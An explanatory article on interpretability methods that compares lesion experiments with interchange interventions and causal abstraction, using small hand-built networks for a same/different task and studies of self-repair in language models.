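# Interchange interventions as an alternative to lesions: do their conclusions hold across differently wired networks?

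## What are lesions, interchange interventions and causal abstraction?

Researchers use lesions and interchange interventions to find out how an artificial neural network produces its answers. In a lesion, also called an ablation, a researcher removes the contribution of one internal part of the network and observes how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher gives that part the value it takes on a different input, and compares the new output with the one that a proposed algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction is the theory behind this comparison, and it defines when a short algorithm counts as a correct, if simplified, description of what a large network does. All three belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings.

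### Networks as causal models

A neural network is a large arithmetic function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number called its activation. The first layer holds the input. Each unit in a later layer takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it and applies a fixed function to the sum, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The weights usually come from training, though in small demonstrations people may choose them by hand.

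This arithmetic already fits the definition of a causal model, which consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the activations are the variables, and the weighted sum followed by ReLU is the rule. In a causal model, a researcher can also set a variable, which means replacing its rule with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. The variable then no longer depends on the input, but it still affects later variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone who has a network's weights can measure and change every variable exactly, which isn't possible with the weather, brains or economies.

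The running example is a small task with four input bits, a1 to a4. The correct output is 1 if the statement "a1 equals a2" has the same truth value as the statement "a3 equals a4", and 0 otherwise. So 0,0,1,1 gives 1 because both pairs match, 0,1,1,0 gives 1 because neither does, and 0,0,1,0 gives 0. Psychologists use a version with shapes or faces to study whether animals and infants can recognise a relation between relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the obvious algorithm as a circuit with two intermediate variables and one output:

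B1 = [a1 = a2]

B2 = [a3 = a4]

C = [B1 = B2]

A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This circuit is the high-level model, the algorithm that a network may or may not carry out. We can also intervene on this model. If we set B2 to 1, B2 no longer depends on a3 and a4, so C equals B1 whatever values a3 and a4 take.

A network can get all sixteen inputs right without following this algorithm. The correct output is 1 exactly when an even number of the four bits are ones, so a procedure that compares a1 with a3 and a2 with a4 gives the same sixteen answers, as does a lookup table. Telling these possibilities apart takes experiments on the network's internals.

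Geiger, Harding and Icard also supply a network with hand-picked weights that does follow the algorithm. It has two hidden layers of four units each (h1 to h4, then g1 to g4) and one output unit y:

h1 = ReLU(a1 − a2), h2 = ReLU(a2 − a1), h3 = ReLU(a3 − a4), h4 = ReLU(a4 − a3)

g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99 g3 − 0.99 g4)

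The network's answer is 1 if y is zero and 0 if y is positive. (The paper's weight matrix lacks the two minus signs before 0.99, without which the network would answer wrongly whenever both pairs differ.) The units h1 and h2 are both 0 when the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 when it differs. The units h3 and h4 do the same for the second pair.

### Lesions

Neuroscientists have long inferred that a brain region is involved in an ability when injury to the region goes with loss of that ability. Ablation applies the same reasoning to neural networks. Common forms of ablation differ in what the researcher substitutes for the original activation, and therefore in what the result can show.

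The zero lesion sets the part's activations to 0 and shows whether the behaviour depends on that part being active. Setting h1 and h2 to 0 makes the network behave as if the first pair always matched, because this network represents a match as two zeros. The network then fails on the eight inputs where the first pair differs.

A mean lesion replaces each activation with its average over a set of inputs. The lesioned part keeps its typical level of activity but no longer varies between inputs, so the lesion tests whether the behaviour needs that variation. Over all sixteen inputs, h1 and h2 each average 0.25, though no input produces the state (0.25, 0.25). With both set to 0.25, y is 0.005 when the second pair matches and 0 when it differs. The intact network behaves this way when the first pair differs, so the lesioned network fails on the eight inputs where the first pair matches.

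In a resampled lesion, the researcher replaces a part's activations with its activations on another input, drawn at random. The part does take these values in normal use, but they don't depend on the current input, so the lesion tests whether the behaviour needs the part's information about that input. With this lesion, the network is right half the time on average. Some researchers add random noise to the activations instead.

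A weight edit changes the parameters and leaves the rules for everything else alone. Setting a connection's weight to zero stops a unit from acting through that connection but not through its others, so the edit tests the connection. Cutting the connections from h1 and h2 to g3 leaves the network correct on all sixteen inputs, but cutting their connections to g1 makes it fail on the four inputs where the first pair differs and the second matches. Researchers also cut many connections at once. In what Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call sub-circuit analysis, they cut everything outside a proposed circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.

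In each case the researcher compares the network's behaviour before and after the damage to see whether performance fell.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention requires a hypothesis, made up of a high-level model and a claim about which part of the network holds which of the model's variables. Suppose the claim is that h1 and h2 together hold B1. The test then has five steps.

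1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the high-level model on the source and note the value of B1. Then run it on the base with B1 set to that value. The resulting C is the prediction.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations of h1 and h2.
4. Run the network on the base, but write the recorded activations into h1 and h2 and let the later layers compute from there.
5. Compare the network's answer with the prediction.

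Take 0,0,1,1 as the base and 1,0,0,1 as the source. In the base both pairs match, so B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1. In the source neither pair matches, so B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and again C = 1. Moving B1 from the source to the base gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, and the high-level model predicts C = 0. The network does the following:

| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 0,0,1,1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
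| Source 1,0,0,1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The prediction holds, though it could easily have failed, since the network outputs 1 on both inputs without an intervention. A zero lesion of h1 and h2 on the same base input would have changed nothing, because both are already 0.

The prediction is even less likely to come true by chance when the network has more than two possible outputs. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that a hidden unit stores the sum of the first two. With 1, 3, 5 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, the researcher copies the unit's value from the source run into the base run. If the unit stores the sum, that value represents 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. Without the intervention, the network outputs 9 for the base and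 15 for the source.

An interchange intervention is mechanically the same operation as a resampled lesion, and some authors use the names interchangeably. In a resampled lesion, the researcher chooses the source without regard to its value of B1 and measures the damage. In an interchange intervention, the researcher knows the source's value of B1 and checks whether the network gives one particular answer, which may well be wrong for the base input.

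### Alignment and causal abstraction

One successful swap is weak evidence, because the network's output could have matched the prediction by chance. The theory of causal abstraction defines what counts as agreement in general, starting from an exact statement of the claim being tested, called an alignment.

An alignment assigns each high-level variable a group of network units and a map from the group's activations to the variable's values. The groups cannot overlap, but the alignment can leave some units unassigned. In the network in the running example, B1 is assigned h1 and h2, B2 is assigned h3 and h4, C is assigned y, and each input bit is assigned its own input unit. The second hidden layer is unassigned. The map for B1 translates (0, 0) into 1, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into 0.

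Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues derive the maps for the intermediate variables automatically, by running both models on the same input and pairing the activations that occur with the value the variable takes. The alignment fails if the same activations are paired with different values. Suppose it had assigned only the unit h1 to B1. That unit is 0 when the first pair is 0,0, which is a match, and also when it is 0,1, which is not, so an activation of 0 would have to translate to both values of B1.

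Taken together, the maps form a function τ (tau), which translates a complete state of the network L into a complete state of the high-level model H. A companion function ω (omega) translates interventions. For example, it turns "set h1 and h2 to 1 and 0" into "set B1 to 0". The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment if

τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

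for every intervention i that ω can translate. Run stands for the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. In words, there are two routes from an intervention on the network to a state of the high-level model. One can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the outcome. Or one can translate the intervention first and run the high-level model under it. The two routes must always end in the same state, and mathematicians then say that the diagram of the routes commutes.

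In the worked swap, the first route leaves the network with (h1, h2) = (1, 0), (h3, h4) = (0, 0) and y = 0.01. τ translates these into B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0, and the second route gives the same three values. The task is small enough to check every case, and the condition holds in all of them. The cases are 16 plain inputs, 256 combinations of base and source for B1, another 256 for B2, and 4,096 combinations that take B1 from one source and B2 from a second.

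The theory of causal abstraction was developed before it was applied to neural networks. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues asked when two models of one system, at different levels of detail, agree about the effects of interventions. They called this relation an exact transformation. It requires the models to agree about those effects, but does not require separate groups of low-level variables for separate high-level ones. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern developed a series of stricter definitions ending in constructive abstraction, which they thought the cleanest and arguably the easiest to use. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains that they wanted stricter definitions because exact transformation seemed too flexible in some examples. Atticus Geiger and co-workers applied the idea to neural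 networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), with interchange interventions as the practical test. The current statement of the theory is the 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction* in the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and large trained networks seldom satisfy it. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a measure that goes back to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

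Under the faulty alignment above, the researcher swaps only h1 and leaves h2 at its base value. If the two values in the source's first pair are equal, the swap works unless the base's first pair is 0,1, so it works in three cases out of four. If the source pair is 1,0, the swap always works. If the source pair is 0,1, it works only when the base pair is also 0,1. The network agrees with the prediction in 176 of the 256 combinations, an IIA of about 0.69. Swapping both h1 and h2 gives an IIA of 1.00. On this task, a network that always gave the same answer would score 0.50, so 0.69 is only 0.19 above that baseline.

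IIA is in general a weaker requirement than the commuting condition because it compares only the outputs, not all the variables. The two requirements are equivalent in the running network because B1 and B2 are in the same layer and only C comes after them.

### Alignment maps and distributed alignment search

So far, every group has consisted of whole units. But in trained networks, a single unit often helps code several variables at once. When that happens, no division of the units into separate groups can isolate each variable, even though the network encodes them all.

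A toy network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, makes the problem concrete. It takes two bits, x1 and x2, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the input rotated by 20 degrees, so that each is a mixture of both bits:

k1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

k2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

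The network outputs "true" if k1 + k2 − 1.8 is positive, which is correct for all four inputs. To test whether k1 holds the first bit, we use 0,1 as the base and 1,1 as the source. The high-level prediction is "true", since the first bit becomes 1 and the second is already 1. The swap combines k1 = 0.60 from the source with k2 = 0.94 from the base. Their sum is 0.26 below 1.8, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails. But rotating the pair (k1, k2) back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that are exactly x1 and x2. If we swap the first of these and rotate forward again, the network outputs "true", as predicted.

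The rotation here is an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates that the researcher applies to a layer before assigning parts of it to variables. An interchange through such a map is a distributed interchange intervention. The researcher transforms the layer's activations on the base and on the source, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, transforms the result back, and lets the network finish its computation. Because the map is invertible, it neither adds nor loses information. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the high-level model an abstraction-under-translation of the network if it is a constructive abstraction after such a change of coordinates. Their definition is relative to the class of maps allowed, which might be rotations only, all invertible linear maps, or any invertible function.

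Nobody can guess the right rotation for a layer with hundreds of units, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues devised distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher first chooses a layer and the number of coordinates each high-level variable will get. The rotation starts as an arbitrary orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. The procedure then draws a base and one or more sources, and the high-level model gives the output that should follow from the swap. The network undergoes the corresponding distributed interchange, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the required one. Gradient descent, the method of small corrections used to train networks, adjusts the matrix to reduce that loss. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, so only the choice of coordinates changes.

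Earlier work searched through candidate groups of units by brute force. DAS replaces that search with an optimisation, though the researcher still has to try different layers and numbers of coordinates. It has reached an IIA of 1.00 on a network trained for the same/different task. Because the optimisation uses the high-level model's answers as its target, a high IIA is weaker evidence that the network implements that model when the optimisation had more freedom to find a match.

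### What each experiment tests

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a lesion study in the same causal language, as a high-level model whose three variables are the input, the output, and a switch that is 1 if the lesion is in place and 0 if it is not. No variable in that model represents the concept under study or its possible values. A lesion of h1 and h2 therefore involves no claim that they distinguish matching pairs from differing ones. The corresponding interchange intervention does involve that claim, because B1 is a variable in the model under test and the network has to respond correctly to each of its values. Researchers use a lesion to test whether the network needs a part, and an interchange intervention to test whether that part carries a named variable.

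## Why can lesions give different answers for networks that behave alike?

A lesion experiment shows only that a network performs ability Y worse after one particular change to part X. To conclude that X does Y in the intact network, a researcher must assume something about the wiring, and networks with identical behaviour can have very different wiring.

Neurologists have long compared abilities to strengthen the inference from lesions. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes a single dissociation, in which damage to brain region a disrupts function A but spares function B. This suggests some independence between A and B, but the damage may also have weakened the brain in a general way that happens to show up in A. A double dissociation adds a second region, b, whose loss disrupts B but spares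 A. General weakness cannot easily explain both results, so researchers attribute A to a and B to b. The 2023 article *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives speech as the typical example, since patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing it and patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. Defenders of the method have traditionally assumed that the mind consists of largely self-contained subsystems, an assumption called modularity that critics have attacked at length.

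### The same task with different wiring

In the hand-built same/different network, h1 and h2 represent a matching first pair as two zeros, so zeroing them causes errors on the eight inputs where that pair differs. Now replace the first hidden layer with these four units and leave all the later weights as they were:

p1 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1), p2 = ReLU(1 − a1 − a2), p3 = ReLU(a3 + a4 − 1), p4 = ReLU(1 − a3 − a4)

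In this version, a matching pair switches one unit on and a differing pair leaves both off, the reverse of the original coding. The later layers only check whether the two pairs give the same total, so the output unit takes the same value as before on all sixteen inputs. But setting p1 and p2 to 0 makes the network fail on the eight inputs where the first pair matches. A researcher who inferred the units' functions directly from the deficits would conclude that h1 and h2 detect differences and that p1 and p2 detect matches. Both sets of units carry the same variable, B1, but the lesions give opposite answers because two zeros encode a match in the original network and a difference in this one.

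Lesioning a part can have no effect on a network's answers if another part is redundant with it. Suppose the original network has a second copy of h1 and h2, called h5 and h6, and the later layers read (h1 + h2 + h5 + h6)/2 instead of h1 + h2. Zeroing h1 and h2 halves the signal, which is still enough for the right answer on every input. Zeroing only h5 and h6 has the same result. The eight errors return only when the researcher zeroes all four, so anyone who lesions one copy at a time will find that the network needs neither.

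A lesion can also cause errors because other parts depend on the missing one for something unrelated to the task. Suppose that a separate unit, whose value is always 1, supplies the constant in the formulas for p1 to p4. This unit carries no information about the input, but setting it to 0 causes errors on six of the sixteen inputs, because all four units downstream now compute something else. (A mean lesion of the same unit changes nothing, since its mean is 1.) Jonas and Kording met this problem on a much larger scale when they disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and recorded which games would no longer boot. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) recounts that some transistors seemed specific to particular games. Jonas and Kording called this result "grossly misleading", since a transistor carries out a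 simple function that isn't specific to any one game.

Opposed parts cause the strangest results. Add two units, e and f, to the second hidden layer of the original network. Both copy the first input bit, and they feed the output unit with weights of +2 and −2, so they cancel and the network behaves as it always did. Lesions give the following errors:

| Units set to 0 | Errors on the 8 inputs whose answer is 0 | Errors on the 8 inputs whose answer is 1 |
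|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| e | 4 | 0 |
| f | 0 | 4 |
| e and f | 0 | 0 |

Neither e nor f has any part in the task, and the network makes no errors when both are removed. But lesioning each unit alone produces a perfect double dissociation. By the usual rule, this would mean that e is responsible for recognising that the two pairs are unlike and f for recognising that they are alike.

### Paradoxical lesion effects

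Brains show this kind of recovery too. The 2024 article *Seeing without a Scene* describes the best-known case, an experiment in which James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain. The cat then neglected whatever was on the opposite side. Sprague next removed the undamaged side's superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct gaze and attention, and some of the lost vision returned. Zavaglia and colleagues count the Sprague effect among many paradoxical lesion effects, in which further damage restores an ability or a damaged brain outperforms a healthy one.

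The usual explanation is that the two sides inhibit each other. Damage to one side weakens it and also reduces its inhibition of the other side, which then suppresses the damaged side even further. A second lesion, on the stronger side, removes that suppression. *Spatial neglect and paradoxical lesion effects in the cat* (Hilgetag, 2000) presents a simple mathematical model of this, based on the known connections of the cat midbrain. In the model, each half of the colliculus adds up its cortical and subcortical inputs and inhibits the other half. The model reproduced a variety of neglect symptoms and the reversal of neglect by a second lesion.

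Such cases led Malcolm Young, Claus Hilgetag and Jack Scannell to examine the rules for inferring function from lesions. In *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference* (1999), they reproduced the paradoxical results with models of the orienting system, which turns the eyes and head towards a stimulus, and showed why neither single nor double dissociation gives reliable conclusions. Their larger study, *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000), simulated damage to parts of the network that links the thalamus and the cortex, and traced how activity fell elsewhere. They then applied each conventional rule of inference to the simulated results, and every rule, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. When a lesion lowers activity far from the injury, the structure whose loss produces a deficit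 need not be the one that performs the function.

Young and his co-authors proposed a more formal kind of inference rather than concluding that lesions are useless. The researcher defines functions mathematically and uses knowledge of the connections, which they considered necessary but not sufficient. On a simple network that reproduced normal, damaged and paradoxically restored orienting, this method recovered detailed and reliable information about what each structure contributed. That is encouraging, but the network's builders already knew the answer, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a network where nobody does.

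### Lesioning every combination

Zavaglia and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, finding out what each region contributes requires measuring behaviour under every combination of intact and damaged regions. Nobody can do that for a brain, but it is much closer to feasible for a small artificial network.

Fakhar and Hilgetag used an artificial neural network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm selected both its connections and their weights. The network has 19 neurons, receives twelve numbers that summarise two frames of the game, and chooses among six actions. Its average score was a mediocre 337, compared with about 1,650 for a human and 148 for random moves. But it had learned something, since its score fell to 175 when the researchers fed it noise and to 129 when they shuffled its weights.

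They first silenced the neurons one at a time. Losing either of two input neurons badly hurt the score, losing most of the others made little difference, and the network played better without two of them. Removing neuron 0, along with all eleven of its connections, did no harm, so the neuron seemed not to matter. But when they cut the connections one at a time, the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, which was one of those eleven.

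The wiring explains the contradiction. Neuron 0 represents "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and an inhibitory connection to itself keeps its activity low. If the researcher cuts the self-connection, input from −4 raises neuron 0's activity above that of the neurons for other actions, and the player stops moving. If the researcher also cuts the connection from −4, neuron 0's activity stays low and the score recovers. This is a Sprague effect in a network with fixed weights, and it needs only a few units.

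To score each part across many combinations, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the parts in the set S are intact. Start from nothing and restore the n parts one by one in some order R. When part i's turn comes, the parts in S_i(R) are already back, and the change in performance is part i's contribution in that order. The Shapley value γ_i averages this over all n! orders:

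γ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R [ v(S_i(R) ∪ {i}) − v(S_i(R)) ]

In the same/different network with two copies of h1 and h2, let v be the number of correct answers. The network gets 16 right with either copy alone and 8 with neither. Whichever copy is restored first adds 8 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 4 when averaged over the possible orders. Single lesions gave each copy a value of 0. For the cancelling units e and f, restoring the first lowers v by 4 and restoring the second raises it by 4. Both average 0, which is right for units with no part in the task.

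Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important, and they traced its importance to the self-connection. Neuron −4 received a large negative value, which they traced to its connection to neuron 0. Single lesions had made that connection look minor, since cutting it alone changes nothing. Multiple lesions therefore revealed both halves of the mechanism.

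The method requires a result for every combination of lesioned parts. With n parts there are 2^n combinations, and in practice there are often too many to test, or most are missing from the data. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into only eight regions, which makes 256 combinations, but their 148 stroke patients supplied fewer than 80 lesion patterns per hemisphere, so a machine-learning model had to predict the results for the rest.

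Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what the part computes. This limit remains even with a complete set of lesions. In the same/different task, if one part is the units for the first pair and the other is the units for the second, each part has a value of 4 whether the units switch on for a match or for a difference. The two networks' values now agree, but they don't show that either part carries the variable B1.

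### Self-repair in language models

Compensation is the complication researchers have met most often when lesioning language models. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues removed one layer's contribution in the language model Chinchilla 7B and found that other layers made up for part of the loss. They called this the "Hydra effect", and it became known as self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), recount the most systematic study that followed, by Rushing and Nanda in 2024. Rushing and Nanda attributed the effect partly to normalisation, which rescales the model's internal signal, and partly to a few late neurons that oppose an earlier part and do so less when that part is removed. They thought a single explanation unlikely. The weights stay fixed in such experiments, so the "repair" involves no learning, and the later parts apply the same arithmetic to a changed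 input.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that lesions can be badly misleading in a well-studied circuit. Given the words "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, contribute much of the signal for that name. The margin between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name is 2.57. Removing all three heads lowers it only to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads but froze the backups at their normal values, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the change in the backups had been preserving the behaviour.

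A single lesion therefore undervalues the main heads, whose loss the backups cover, and also the backups, which have little to do while the main heads are intact. The same/different network can have a backup of this kind. Let h5 and h6 act only through a later unit

b = ReLU(h5 + h6 − h1 − h2)

and let the rest of the network read h1 + h2 + b. In the intact network, b is 0 on every input, and removing it changes nothing. But if a researcher zeroes h1 and h2, b takes on exactly the values that their sum used to have, and the network still gets everything right. A unit with the same outgoing connections that stays at 0 even then would look identical to b in the intact network. Gong and colleagues prove the general point: a part's activation, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of removing it alone can all be the same for a perfectly dormant backup and for an irrelevant part.

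Their remedy is to lesion twice. They measure how much the output changes when they remove a candidate head from the intact model, and again when the main heads are already missing, then rank the candidates by the increase. On GPT-2's name task, this ranks a known backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, no better than chance, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their removal does. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance, and it is much less precise outside this circuit. Across twelve further tests, the ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

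Ahmad and colleagues dispute the picture of a backup that switches on. In their account, many of the compensating parts are counterweights, which pull against the main signal all the time. Removing the signal weakens their pull, and an observer mistakes this for repair. To test the idea they had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the true/false signal in those neurons by degrees instead of deleting it. On their scale, a dose λ of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is a neutral midpoint and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. If a later part r switches on only after a loss, its contribution E_r should stay flat and then jump. They found something close to a straight line:

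E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is what the part contributes at the midpoint, and γ_r is a fixed slope (unrelated to the Shapley value above). The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later parts examined, and negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well.

On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' figures fit this reasonably well, since the backups already contributed 0.57 before anything was removed. But a graded response in these two tasks doesn't rule out truly dormant backups in others.

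The dose scale also explains why different kinds of ablation disagree. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of −4, which injects a "false" signal four times as strong as a real one instead of removing the signal. A mean lesion comes closer to neutral on average, but can still be far from neutral on individual statements. In each case the dose depends on the data, and the researcher usually doesn't know it.

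### Where lesions agree

Lesions require no hypothesis about what a part represents, so a researcher can use them to find out which parts matter before anyone has proposed an algorithm, and later to expose an alignment that passed an interchange test for the wrong reason. For a coarse enough question, the choice of lesion may not change the answer.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models, like human brains, use separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, and estimated which neurons would change the answer most if they took their values from the other problem in the pair. They then lesioned the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on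 a different task. Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

In these lesions, each neuron took its value from the other problem in the pair, and Han and colleagues used the swap only to measure damage. On one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they repeated the experiment with mean and zero lesions. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains:

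| Domain of the lesioned neurons | Swapped values | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The loss is larger within the domain in all twelve cells. Han and colleagues also tested the reverse comparison, measuring how much neurons from other domains affect a given domain's tasks. The pattern was the same, although it was not quite statistically significant for social reasoning under swapped values (p = 0.066).

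The sizes of the effects vary much more between methods. For physical reasoning, swapped values lowered accuracy about eight times as much as means did. Some of this difference is expected, because a swapped value pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, and because Han and colleagues picked the neurons by estimating the effect of such a swap. The order of the domains also changes. With zero lesions, the language neurons look the most important to their own domain, but with the other two methods, the formal reasoning neurons do.

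## Do interchange interventions agree where lesions disagree?

Interchange interventions can agree on networks where lesions disagree, if the researcher swaps the right set of units. Four small networks allow an exact comparison. All four solve the same/different task on all sixteen inputs, but only three do so by computing B1 and B2.

### Four networks with the same answers

All four networks end by comparing two units, u and v:

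y = ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(v − u)

Each network answers 1 if y is zero and 0 if y is positive, so it answers 1 exactly when u equals v. The networks differ in how they compute u and v.

Network 1 has one unit for B1 and one for B2:

u = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), v = ReLU(1 − h3 − h4)

With h1 to h4 as in the original hand-built network, u is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it differs, and v does the same for the second pair.

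Network 2 adds an exact copy of u, called u′, and compares v with the larger of u and u′. Ordinary units can do this, because the larger of the two equals u′ + ReLU(u − u′).

Network 3 uses the opposite code, with 1 for a difference and 0 for a match:

u = ReLU(h1 + h2), v = ReLU(h3 + h4)

Two reversed codes are equal whenever the original codes are equal, so the comparison at the end stays the same.

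Network 4 pairs the bits differently, so its u is 1 if a1 equals a3, and its v is 1 if a2 equals a4. Two bits are equal exactly when their sum is even. So u equals v exactly when a1 + a3 and a2 + a4 are both even or both odd, which means the sum of all four bits is even. That is also when the correct answer is 1, so network 4 is right on every input, although none of its units records whether a1 equals a2.

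### Setting one unit to zero

Suppose a researcher sets u to 0 in each network, leaves the copy u′ in network 2 alone, and tests all sixteen inputs equally often.

| Network | Accuracy after the lesion | Inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1: one unit per variable | 50% | the 8 where a1 = a2 |
| 2: two copies of the B1 unit | 100% | none |
| 3: reversed code | 50% | the 8 where a1 ≠ a2 |
| 4: different algorithm | 50% | the 8 where a1 = a3 |

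In networks 1, 3 and 4, the lesion causes an error whenever u would have been 1, because changing one side of the comparison always reverses the answer. Networks 1 and 3 therefore fail on opposite inputs, like the two codings compared in the last section. In network 2, the lesion causes no error because the other copy is intact.

The contrast between networks 1 and 3 comes entirely from the choice of zero as the lesion value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise finds no reason to treat it as neutral.

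Accuracy after the lesion does not show which networks share an algorithm. It differs between networks 1 and 2, which share one, and is the same for networks 1 and 4, which do not. A researcher who also checks which inputs each network gets wrong can tell network 4 from network 1, but those errors make networks 1 and 3 look like opposites.

A mean lesion removes that disagreement between networks 1 and 3, but it also makes network 4 indistinguishable from them. The average of u is 0.5 in all three networks. Since 0.5 never equals v, each lesioned network always answers 0 and fails on the same eight inputs, those whose correct answer is 1. In network 2, a mean lesion of one copy causes four errors, on the inputs where both pairs differ.

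### Swapping the same unit

Now suppose the researcher swaps u instead of setting it to zero. In the earlier example, with 0,0,1,1 as the base and 1,0,0,1 as the source, the high-level model predicts an answer of 0. The table gives each network's answer in this example and its interchange intervention accuracy for B1 over all 256 combinations of base and source.

| Units swapped | Answer in the example | Combinations that agree | IIA |
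|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, u | 0 | 256 | 100% |
| Network 2, one copy | 1 | 192 | 75% |
| Network 2, both copies | 0 | 256 | 100% |
| Network 3, u | 0 | 256 | 100% |
| Network 4, u | 1 | 128 | 50% |

In network 1, the swap leaves u equal to the source's B1 and v equal to the base's B2. The network then compares them, as the high-level model does, so it always gives the predicted answer. The same holds in network 3, where both codes are reversed. The researcher doesn't need to know whether 1 stands for a match or a difference, because the swapped value comes from the network itself and is already in its code. Setting the value to zero instead imposes one of those two meanings without the researcher knowing which.

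In network 2, swapping one copy leaves the other at its base value, and the network uses the larger of the two. This gives the wrong value of B1 only if the base pair matches and the source pair differs, which happens in a quarter of the combinations. The other three quarters include 128 combinations where the base and source have the same B1, so the swap changes nothing. When their B1 values differ, the swap works only half the time.

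Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate, since either copy is enough to signal a match. Putting a match into one copy changes the result, but removing a match from one copy does not. If network 2 used the smaller of the two copies, it would be an AND gate, and the swap would fail when it put a match in rather than when it removed one, again with an IIA of 75%. Accuracy after a zero lesion of one copy would then be 50% instead of 100%, although the network would still carry the same variable in the same two units.

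The OR gate also shows why a successful swap does not prove that the swapped part is the only one carrying a variable. If the base pair differs and the source pair matches, swapping either copy reverses network 2's answer, so a researcher who tried only one copy might call it the mechanism for B1. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against this inference because a patch that changes behaviour shows that the part is sufficient for the change, but other parts may be equally sufficient.

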